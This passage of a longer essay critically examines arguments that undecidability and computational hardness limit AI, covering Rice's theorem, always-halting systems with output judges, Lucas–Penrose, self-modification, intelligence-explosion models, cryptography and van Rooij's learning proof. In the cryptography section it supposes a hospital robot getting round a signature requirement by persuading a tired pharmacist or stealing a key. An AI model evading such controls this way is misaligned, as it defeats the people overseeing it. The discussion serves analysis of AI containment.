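Alfonseca and colleagues got from all programs to one superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine could run any program. CSER replied that an engineer could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program but normally has reasons for choosing one. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar leap, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing to the conclusion that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The ability to run any program does not make a system unpredictable.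 But if a system runs whatever code strangers send it, no method can predict the result for every piece of code, so its designers would have to restrict the code or limit how long it runs.

### Traits that depend on how a machine works

Fox objects that Rice's theorem does not cover every trait people want a machine to have. Suppose two machines have the same input-output behaviour, but one writes a secret on its tape and erases it before answering, while the other never writes it. Anyone watching the first machine's tape could learn the secret. "Never leaks a secret" therefore depends on more than input-output behaviour, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox concludes that whether an algorithm could decide this trait is still an open question.

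Fox is right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply, but the trait is still undecidable. We can show this with the two-instruction program from the hospital example by making its second instruction "write the secret on the tape". If the program runs T in a code that cannot spell out the secret by accident, it leaks the secret exactly when T halts.

Fox's objection works better for traits that involve speed. In one of Fox's examples, a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that finds the best answer an hour later has failed. The two-instruction program is no use here, because running T might take a century.

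If a program always stops within a million steps, it can read at most a million symbols of its input. A checker could run it on every input up to that length, so the problem is decidable, although the check would take far longer than the age of the universe. This works only if the limit is a fixed number. The engineer's switch software had a time limit that grew with the length of the signal, and no algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is safe. Fox's definition allows limits that grow in this way, so adding a time limit to a trait is not enough to make it decidable.

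### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that are certain to halt. A basic neural network already meets this condition because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then stops. If its inputs also have a fixed length of L bits, a checker could test all 2^L of them.

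The title is an overstatement. The switch software always halts, yet its safety is still undecidable, so the argument also depends on the fixed input length. Testing every input is also impractical for most purposes. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a manageable number. At a billion billion tests a second, 2^80 tests would take two weeks and cover only ten-character inputs.

Their more practical proposal is a filter, in which a second program, the judge, checks each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects the output, the system instead returns a fixed response that the judge accepts, such as "ask a pharmacist". Nobody has to test inputs, because rejected outputs never leave the system. The 50-milligram instruction is a very simple filter of this kind. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge. "Good advice for this patient" is harder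 to define than a dose limit.

A language model stops after a set number of words because the software around it cuts it off, but an AI agent may call the model repeatedly with no guarantee of ever stopping. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. They also suggest subtracting a growing time penalty from the system's reward, so that continuing eventually loses more reward than it could gain. The counter is safer because the penalty works only if the system actually chooses its actions to maximise that reward. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, a system that always halts may still behave badly. They claim only that halting makes its behaviour possible to check.

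### Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

Another argument uses these ideas to show that machines cannot match human mathematicians. It starts from formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check every step. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unprovable. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.)

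The halting problem shows why, at least for a system that proves only true statements. Suppose that whenever a program runs forever, such a system could prove that it does. Anyone could then decide whether a program halts by running it while a second computer listed all the system's proofs. Eventually, either the program would halt or a proof that it never halts would appear. Since no method can decide halting for every program, some program must run forever without the system being able to prove it.

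The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that no machine can do everything a mathematician can. For any machine that proves theorems, Gödel's method produces a statement that the machine cannot prove if the machine is consistent. Lucas and Penrose claimed that a mathematician can see that this statement is true.

But the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the machine is consistent. Gödel's method establishes that the statement is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. A mathematician may be confident that a few familiar axioms are consistent, but nobody could tell by inspection whether a machine complicated enough to reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning was consistent.

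Nobody knows that human mathematicians reason consistently either. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that those laws were inconsistent. A machine that faithfully copied a mathematician might copy some contradictions, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it, because the theorem covers only consistent systems.

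Turing had answered an early form of this argument in 1950. He accepted that every machine fails on some questions, but observed that people had asserted "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who finds a question one machine gets wrong has not beaten all machines at once. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but that doesn't make them better reasoners than Lucas.

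### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions in 2026. In May, The Decoder's article *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample takes very little time to verify.

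On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers the next day. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still have to make sure that the statement proved in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the result as a proof of the classical conjecture.

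Gödel's theorem does not rule out original mathematics by machines, and these results are no evidence against the theorem. Gödel proved that every such system leaves some statements unprovable, but he did not show that any famous conjecture was among them. The Riemann hypothesis turns out not to be one of them for Lean. Lean is still a formal system, so by another of Gödel's results, it can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

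The new proofs don't directly refute Lucas and Penrose either. Lucas and Penrose claimed that a person could always find some statement that a given machine couldn't prove, and that could be true even of a machine that had proved a thousand hard theorems. Alpöge also guided the search for the Riemann proof, although he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion. The reason to reject the Lucas–Penrose argument is still the gap that Turing pointed out.

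The Riemann proof makes it harder to argue that people accept mathematics because they can see it is true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now, mathematicians accept the result because they trust the checkers.

### A theorem about trust

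In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, FORC, 2026), Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted and reason at human level all at once. A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

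Suppose A is a system that examines programs and may report that a program "always halts". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is a program P together with a record of A's work on P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "always halts". If not, G stops. If so, G runs P on the same input G received and outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because G runs P only when A has reported that P always halts. Now suppose A reported that G always halts. If someone then gave G its own text and the record of that report, G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So an accurate A can never report that G always halts, even though people who trust A can work out that G does.

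The mathematics is correct, but the human solution depends on the assumption that A is accurate. Someone who trusts A because it did well in tests has evidence for that assumption, but not a proof. A could also prove the same conditional statement, that G always halts if A is accurate. A second AI system allowed to assume A's accuracy could solve the problem just as people do. The theorem therefore establishes a difference between a system and those who trust it, whether they are people or machines.

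It would also rule out people. If a mathematician never made a mistake and a program could reproduce their reasoning, then by the same proof, colleagues who trusted the mathematician could solve a problem that the mathematician could not, so the mathematician would not reason at human level. A definition of human-level reasoning that excludes an infallible mathematician is too strict.

Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines in general, and they say that a system covered by their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also address the objection that real computers have limited time. For any limit of T steps, they construct a program that does not halt within T steps, and prove that an accurate A needs nearly T steps to determine this, while people who trust A have a short argument for it. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses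 the theorem as being about infinity, but the short argument still assumes that A is accurate.

### Can a proof of safety survive self-modification?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a proof of safety can still hold after an AI system modifies itself. The paper's theorem covers rules of self-modification that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meet some technical conditions. For such a rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next modification will change its safety status. This is another application of Rice's theorem, here to the property of keeping the same safety status.

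Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This does not follow, because a theorem about all programs does not rule out a proof about one of them. Suppose the hospital's robot learns about a new drug every night and rewrites most of its own software, but cannot alter the instruction that limits orders to 50 milligrams or add any other way to place an order. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a short proof shows that every future version obeys the limit, because the first version does and each version passes the same instruction on to the next.

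Gumbau Mezquita could answer that this robot isn't general in the paper's sense, which covers only systems that can modify themselves without restriction. But then the conclusion is only that nobody can certify a system that could turn itself into anything, and the hospital has no reason to buy such a system.

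## Checking an argument from computationally hard problems

Many problems have a method that always works but takes far too long on large inputs. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. According to *Computational Complexity*, the best known algorithms take roughly 2^n steps for n cities. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Several writers have concluded from problems like this that even a vastly intelligent machine would gain little from its intelligence.

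### Naam's argument about self-improving AI

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam used this argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* against Vernor Vinge's forecast that AI systems would design better AI systems in less and less time. Naam argued that most real-world problems get much harder as they get bigger. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, when computational chemistry began, yet exact calculations are still infeasible for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the chemical system is twice as big.

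*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes a worked example from Naam's original post. The example assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, and that a team builds an AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team. Naam concluded that this system could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from a square root. If a designer of intelligence 1 can produce a mind of intelligence 1, then a designer of intelligence 2 does twice as much work, which is enough for a mind of intelligence √2, or 1.41, about 70% of the designer's own.

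But in the example a team of intelligence 1 produced a mind of intelligence 2, so the calculation contradicts its own starting point. Gwern also points out that the system could get a successor 100% as intelligent by copying itself. Naam has since revised the figures. If intelligence 1 produces intelligence 2, then intelligence x produces 2√x. The first AI system, which has intelligence 2, designs one of intelligence 2√2, or 2.83, which is about 40% better. That system designs one of intelligence 3.36, about 19% better, and later systems approach 4 without reaching it.

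This ceiling depends on unstated assumptions, including that every designer starts from scratch and has only as much time as the original team. Suppose instead that each system can build on its predecessor's work, and that the team took a year to build the first one. A mind of intelligence x takes x²/4 years of the team's effort, so getting from 2 to 4 takes 4 − 1 = 3 team-years, which a system of intelligence 2 finishes in 18 months. Getting from 4 to 8 takes 12 team-years, or three years at an intelligence of 4, and getting from 8 to 16 takes six years. There is no ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so Naam is still right that this is not a takeoff.

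The example also holds computing power fixed. Suppose every system starts from scratch again, but the first runs as two copies, its successor as four and the next as eight. If the copies share the work perfectly, the successors have intelligence 2√(2×2) = 4, 2√(4×4) = 8 and 2√(8×8) = 16, so intelligence doubles every year. This is too generous, because real teams never share work that well. Still, Naam admits in a follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, that the post's curves leave out new hardware and the general improvement of chips.

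The square comes only from an analogy with chemistry, and the result depends heavily on it. If difficulty grew more slowly than intelligence, each doubling would be quicker than the last, even on fixed hardware. In a model of AI software research quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doublings likewise speed up if the returns to research are above a threshold and slow down if they are below it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a middle case, in which progress speeds up only by some multiple, and argues that speeding up AI could be dangerous because safety research might not speed up as much. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which requires combining several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

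Naam cites Intel as a real case. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones, and no takeoff followed. Each doubling took Intel roughly the same time. This is good evidence against an explosion, but it doesn't fit a model in which progress levels off after one more doubling. Intel avoided that ceiling partly because its resources were not fixed.

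### Hard problems as walls

The venture capital firm Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* makes a broader argument. It objects that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence", because the word has no exact definition. Computational hardness does have one, and it applies to every algorithm, however clever its author. The essay concludes that AI systems, like people, are surrounded by hard problems, and that engineers who want to contain an AI system should rely on hard problems to do it, as cryptographers do.

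The complaint about definitions is fair, and it counts against Naam too. If intelligence has no unit, nobody can say that designing it gets harder as the square. But the essay needs a connection between hardness, which is exact, and what a machine can accomplish in the world, which is not. Gwern tries to supply the missing steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or otherwise in a difficult class.
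2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So AI systems, separately or together, will make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the steps but regards each of the first five as questionable or false. But the conclusion is stronger than Naam's. Naam thinks human-level digital minds are possible and that their arrival would be "a big deal", so showing that AI could matter a great deal does not refute him.

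### Hard in general, often easy in practice

NP-hardness is usually a result about exact answers in the worst case, but the first two steps treat it as a fact about the tasks people actually face. Gwern's best example is the travelling salesman problem. People have found the shortest tour of a set of 85,900 cities. There are more than 2^85,900 possible tours, a number with over 25,000 digits, but the software could rule out nearly all of them without trying them.

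Accepting a nearly perfect answer helps even more. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. They knew this without knowing the shortest tour because they had also calculated a minimum length for any tour. For a van that drives 200 kilometres a day, an error of that size is about 95 metres.

Gwern also cites software that plans a series of actions by translating the task into a satisfiability problem, a class that includes 3-SAT. In 2012 the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen reported solving such a problem with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, without the program having to undo a choice. By contrast, Szeider found that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is no use on any input a computer could store.

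These figures are for successes, and the same kind of software can fail on much smaller problems. For example, 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 20 holes. A child can see this by counting, but the time that the most common kind of satisfiability program needs to prove it grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The size of a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is, and a problem that is hopeless with one method may be easy with another.

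Engineers often get around a limit by using a fact about their particular inputs. Sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time provably takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can go through the list once and count how many times each mark occurs. This method doesn't compare marks with each other, so the lower bound doesn't apply.

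Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, also shows why the particular inputs matter. He says in his follow-up post that some important cases are exponentially difficult, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, predicts the shapes of many proteins well. It learned from shapes that biologists had already measured, rather than solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably, so the ones in living things are unlikely to be the worst cases.

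Gwern's list of ways around hardness includes randomness, which helps less. A randomised method may give a wrong answer, but running it again can reduce the risk. If a test wrongly approves a bad answer at most one time in four, the chance that 20 independent runs all approve it is at most 1 in 4^20 (about one in a trillion). However, most theorists believe that randomness cannot make an intractable problem tractable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, lists OpenAI's October proof of a related result, that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

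People can also change the problem. Gwern mentions warehouses that put barcodes on the floor so that robots always know where they are. A hospital whose robot can't read doctors' handwriting can require typed prescriptions. The robot then no longer needs to read handwriting, even though handwriting is as hard to read as before. Such changes are hard to anticipate, because you can't tell from a proof about one problem whether people will choose to solve a different one.

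### What extra computing power buys

The next step in the argument is that the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than other agents. This is true for a method that takes 2^n steps, because multiplying the computing power by a million adds only 20 to n, but it is false for a method that takes n² steps, where the same increase handles inputs a thousand times as large. Complexity theorists consider n² growth tractable, so Naam's worked example, which uses n², is not about an intractable problem.

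Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and how well the program is written. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ a thousandfold in speed. Gwern mistakenly gives quantum computers as one way to improve constant factors. They would make the running time of some chemistry calculations grow more slowly with the size of the problem, but each of their operations is much slower and more expensive than an ordinary computer's.

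Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, observes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, an AI system would only need better rules of thumb than people have, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Because the limit applies equally to both sides, we can't infer from it which side would win, or rely on hardness alone to protect people from a more capable machine.

### What a small advantage is worth

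The argument assumes that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards, and contests are the clearest exception. The best chess program of 2016 had an Elo rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest was about 2882. By the Elo formula, the program's expected score in a single game against him is 0.94. Although the program couldn't play perfect chess, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches against Carlsen if no games were drawn.

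Business can work like this too. Suppose a delivery firm earns £100 for every £97 it spends. If better planning cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises from £3 to £3.97, or by nearly a third. Gwern argues that removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency would therefore give such a firm a major advantage. But the travelling-salesman figures count against this example. If the firm's software already finds routes within 0.05% of the best, a more intelligent route planner could save almost nothing more, because people have nearly solved the problem even though it is NP-hard.

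Gwern answers the fifth step by arguing that small advantages can also build up. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about 60% more money after 50 years. Gwern also compares humans with cats, which have about 760 million neurons to our 86 billion. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still went to the Moon. The comparison is loose, since elephants have about 267 billion neurons and haven't developed technology like ours.

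Finally, to change the world, an AI system doesn't need to solve harder problems than people do. Each new pharmacist takes years to train, but a company with one AI system as good as an average pharmacist can run a million copies if it has enough computers, and theorems about hard problems don't limit this.

### When complexity is a good guide

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern and overstates the case by claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. Somebody who knows a problem's complexity usually has a better idea of its difficulty than somebody who doesn't, though there are exceptions in both directions. For example, sorting takes about n log n comparisons, which is a good reason to expect that a computer can sort a hospital's patient list. Similarly, the belief that ordinary computers can't simulate large quantum systems efficiently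 was a good reason for chemists to look for approximations.

A complexity result is an even better guide when it covers typical inputs and approximate answers, because those are usually what people need. A worst-case result alone is most useful when the answer has to be exact, the inputs will keep growing, and nobody knows a pattern in them to exploit. It also matters when an opponent chooses the inputs, since the opponent may look for the worst ones.

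Complexity is especially useful for ruling out a particular plan. Suppose someone proposes medical software that considers every combination of 100 yes-or-no symptoms separately. There are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, so the plan will fail on any computer. Software will have to diagnose patients in some other way, but this is no evidence that it can't do so.

### Proved limits and believed limits

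All of this assumes that the problems are hard, but many of the limits people cite are conjectures. The Fourier transform shows why this matters. It can convert a sound recording into the strengths of the pitches in it, and MRI scanners and mobile phones use it constantly. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has taken about n log n steps for n samples, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Many people believed this was the best possible.

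In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm. Aaronson gives its running time as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". If we ignore constants, the algorithm saves less than a hundred-thousandth of a single step on a million samples. That was still enough to refute the belief that no improvement was possible at all.

On 24 November OpenAI proved how far the improvement can go. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result concerns linear circuits, in which each step takes two numbers already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. The proof shows that every linear circuit for the transform needs at least some constant times n√(log n) steps, and that some circuits come arbitrarily close to this growth rate.

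The new result does not contradict earlier proofs that n log n steps were necessary. In 1973, for example, Jacques Morgenstern proved this for circuits in which no constant is larger than 1, so the new circuits must use larger constants. The mistake was to think that his limit would also hold without that restriction. The new lower bound covers only linear circuits, so a program that did something other than add up multiples of its inputs might conceivably beat it.

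The practical gain is modest even if the new method has no extra overhead:

| Number of samples | n log n | n√(log n) | Possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 10,240 | 3,238 | 3.2 times |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 21 million | 4.7 million | 4.5 times |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 44 trillion | 7 trillion | 6.3 times |

The new method almost certainly has extra overhead. If each of its steps were equivalent to ten of the old method's, it would be faster only for more than 2^100 samples, which no computer could store. Maier adds that counting steps leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which takes up most of the running time of real programs. Hospitals will therefore keep using the old method in their scanners.

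Some believed limits turned out to be real. In October OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each rule links two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from games in which hardly any can. Theorists cared about the conjecture because they had shown that it would imply exact limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate many other problems.

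For example, suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are in different rooms. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. If the conjecture was true, guaranteeing 88% was NP-hard. That limit used to depend on two unproved assumptions, the conjecture and P ≠ NP, but now depends only on P ≠ NP. The limit applies to what a method can guarantee, so the host may well do better on an ordinary guest list.

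Approximation is therefore a less dependable way around hardness than the world tour example suggests. For some problems, guaranteeing an answer slightly closer to the best is as hard as finding the best answer.

Experts' beliefs have a mixed record here. Aaronson writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. Another result in the October release, about building quantum operations with the help of an ordinary lookup function, contradicted what most specialists expected. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists both new proofs of hardness and new fast algorithms, so not all of the results in the release showed that problems were easier to solve.

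The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the beliefs that failed. It implied that no method for finding k people who all know one another is much better than checking every group of k people. Computational Complexity lists this among the results that depended on the hypothesis. This result may still be true, but it has lost its support. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, 18-page refutation a month after the hypothesis was first refuted. They used ChatGPT extensively, though they credit themselves with the main ideas. Failing to find a refutation for 27 years had looked like evidence that none existed, even though a proof this short was possible.

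### Cryptography

Hard problems limit machines most firmly in cryptography, because cryptographers choose the problems for that purpose. A 128-bit secret key has 2^128 possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. If a computer were a million times faster, users could offset its advantage by adding 20 bits to the key, which would take them hardly any extra computation.

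Most of the usual ways around a hard problem don't work here. An attacker can't settle for an approximate answer, because a key that is 99% right normally opens nothing. The designers also try to avoid patterns in the keys that an attacker could exploit.

However, a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key, and NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this because it concerns only the worst cases. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Adi Shamir was able to break the basic version in 1982 because the lists it produced were much easier to solve than the worst ones. Pebblebed's essay is right that a practical proof of P = NP would be a disaster for cryptography, but a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that any cipher is secure.

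Cryptographers therefore rely on assumptions about typical cases. The evidence for these is mostly that many capable people have tried to break the systems and failed, the same kind of evidence people had for the n log n limit. Pebblebed's 2025 essay said that serious people were mostly not worried that strong AI would make cryptography obsolete, because complexity theory is such strong mathematics. Complexity theory is strong, but nobody has used it to prove the assumptions that cryptography needs.

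AI systems tested some of these assumptions in 2026. Many newer ciphers designed to resist quantum computers use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. One hard lattice problem is finding the grid point closest to a given position. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists a proof that even approximate answers to this problem are hard to find. This worst-case result doesn't show that typical keys are secure. For some lattice ciphers, theorists can prove that a method for breaking typical keys would also solve the worst cases of a related lattice problem. That is a much better foundation than Merkle and Hellman had, although nobody has proved that the related problem is hard.

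On 30 November Anthropic published results that an AI model had found about lattices (regular grids of points), including a new quantum attack on problems that use lattices with extra algebraic structure. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n. For example, when n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, n^(log n) rises from 2^100 to 2^121, while 2^n rises from 2^1024 to 2^2048. Making keys longer therefore adds much less security against such an attack than the designers expected.

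CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the current US standards for such ciphers. At the sizes people use, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also says the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether this will make the standards any easier to break. Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. The panel recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards and combine ciphers with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery can't defeat them all.

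Five days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not describe the weaknesses, except to say that they "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. Nobody had ever proved these systems secure, so the discoveries did not contradict a theorem. People had trusted the systems because they had survived attempts to break them, and that record can become less reassuring when new kinds of attacker appear.

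A secure cipher may not keep an attacker out. Gwern recalls that the documents Edward Snowden leaked described how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and stole keys, all of which can work even if the cipher's mathematics is perfect. This is a difficulty for Pebblebed's proposal to use computationally hard problems to contain AI systems. Suppose a hospital's robot can't order morphine without a pharmacist's digital signature. The robot may be unable to forge the signature, but it could persuade a tired pharmacist to sign, or find the signing key on a badly protected computer. The hospital should still require signatures, because it is easier to guard a key and train the pharmacists than to watch everything the robot does.

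## Checking a proof that learning from data cannot reach human ability

Cryptographers can choose problems that are hard for nearly every key. Nobody chose the problem of learning to behave like a person for its difficulty, so anyone who calls it intractable has to prove it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues present what they believe is such a proof. It is worth examining because it states its assumptions openly and the mathematics works, but the conclusion about AI does not follow.

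### The engineer's problem

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI system by training it on examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They ask whether Ingenia can find such a program in a reasonable time.

Each example pairs a situation, s, with a behaviour, b, which is something a person did in that situation. A situation is a string of n bits (0s and 1s), and a behaviour is a string of m bits. The distribution D determines how often each pair turns up, and Ingenia can draw samples from it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s.

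Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe each prescription, so n is 20. A pharmacist can fill the prescription, phone the doctor, question the patient or refuse. Two bits can label these four responses, so m is 2. If a human pharmacist might reasonably give either of two responses to a prescription, then |B_s|/|B|, the number of human-like behaviours divided by the number of possible ones, is 2/4. A program that picked at random would therefore respond acceptably half the time.

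Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to write a program for some algorithm A, using at most K bits of memory. With probability at least δ(n), A must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn from D. The right side is the score for random guessing plus a small margin. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny but must be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. For example, 1/n² qualifies, but 1/2^n shrinks too fast. If δ and ε are both 1/n, Ingenia needs only one attempt in twenty to produce a program that handles 55% of these prescriptions acceptably.

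Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. Ingenia's samples are random, unbiased and free of errors, whereas real engineers often use text scraped from the internet. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and knows that a good enough program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that the real task is at least as hard as this one.

### The proof

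The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. The solver can draw samples of pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y has one. The solver also gets a number k and a promise that one of these statements is true:

1. Some fast program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of at most k bits, fast or slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

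The solver has to determine which statement is true. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by at most 1/2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. The solver still can't easily tell this case from the one where perfect prediction is possible, because it isn't given a perfect program, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists.

Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method, M, that solved AI-by-Learning. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

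1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K equal to k, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M produces on new samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program does non-negligibly better than chance, answer that the first statement is true. Otherwise, answer that the second is.

If the first statement is true, a program that beats chance exists, and some of M's runs will find one. If the second is true, no program M produces can pass the test. With n at 10,000 and ε at 1/n, passing means being right 50.01% of the time, and about 400 million test samples are enough to distinguish this from 50%. The number of samples needed grows like n², not 2^n.

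So M would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, even one that makes random choices, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If they are right, M doesn't exist either. This conditional result is the Ingenia theorem.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning from data will not produce human-level AI in the next few decades, and that any systems built in the meantime are "decoys". They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning and perception, because each has to handle an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by building a mind in pieces, since a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

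Van Rooij and colleagues do not think that the apparent successes of AI count against their argument. They argue that every existing system came from a procedure that somebody finished or cut short, so it cannot have solved an intractable problem. However impressive the system seems, it must be "wrong in exponentially many situations". If engineers think their system is very human-like, van Rooij and colleagues reply that the engineers are "not testing it critically enough".

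This would be a reasonable reply if the theorem covered those systems. If someone advertised a program that solved the halting problem, it would be right to look for the mistake. But van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail even Ingenia's very low standard, which is hard to believe. If each character in a reply can be any of 100 symbols, there are 10^200 possible replies 100 characters long. Even if 10^100 of them were things a person might say, a random reply would be acceptable only once in 10^100 tries. If the situation is a question 1,000 bits long and ε is 1/n, a program passes if it replies acceptably about once in a thousand tries. Language models do far better than that in ordinary conversation.

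Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer without limit. But then it doesn't show that a system fails at the lengths people actually use.

### Guerzhoy's objection

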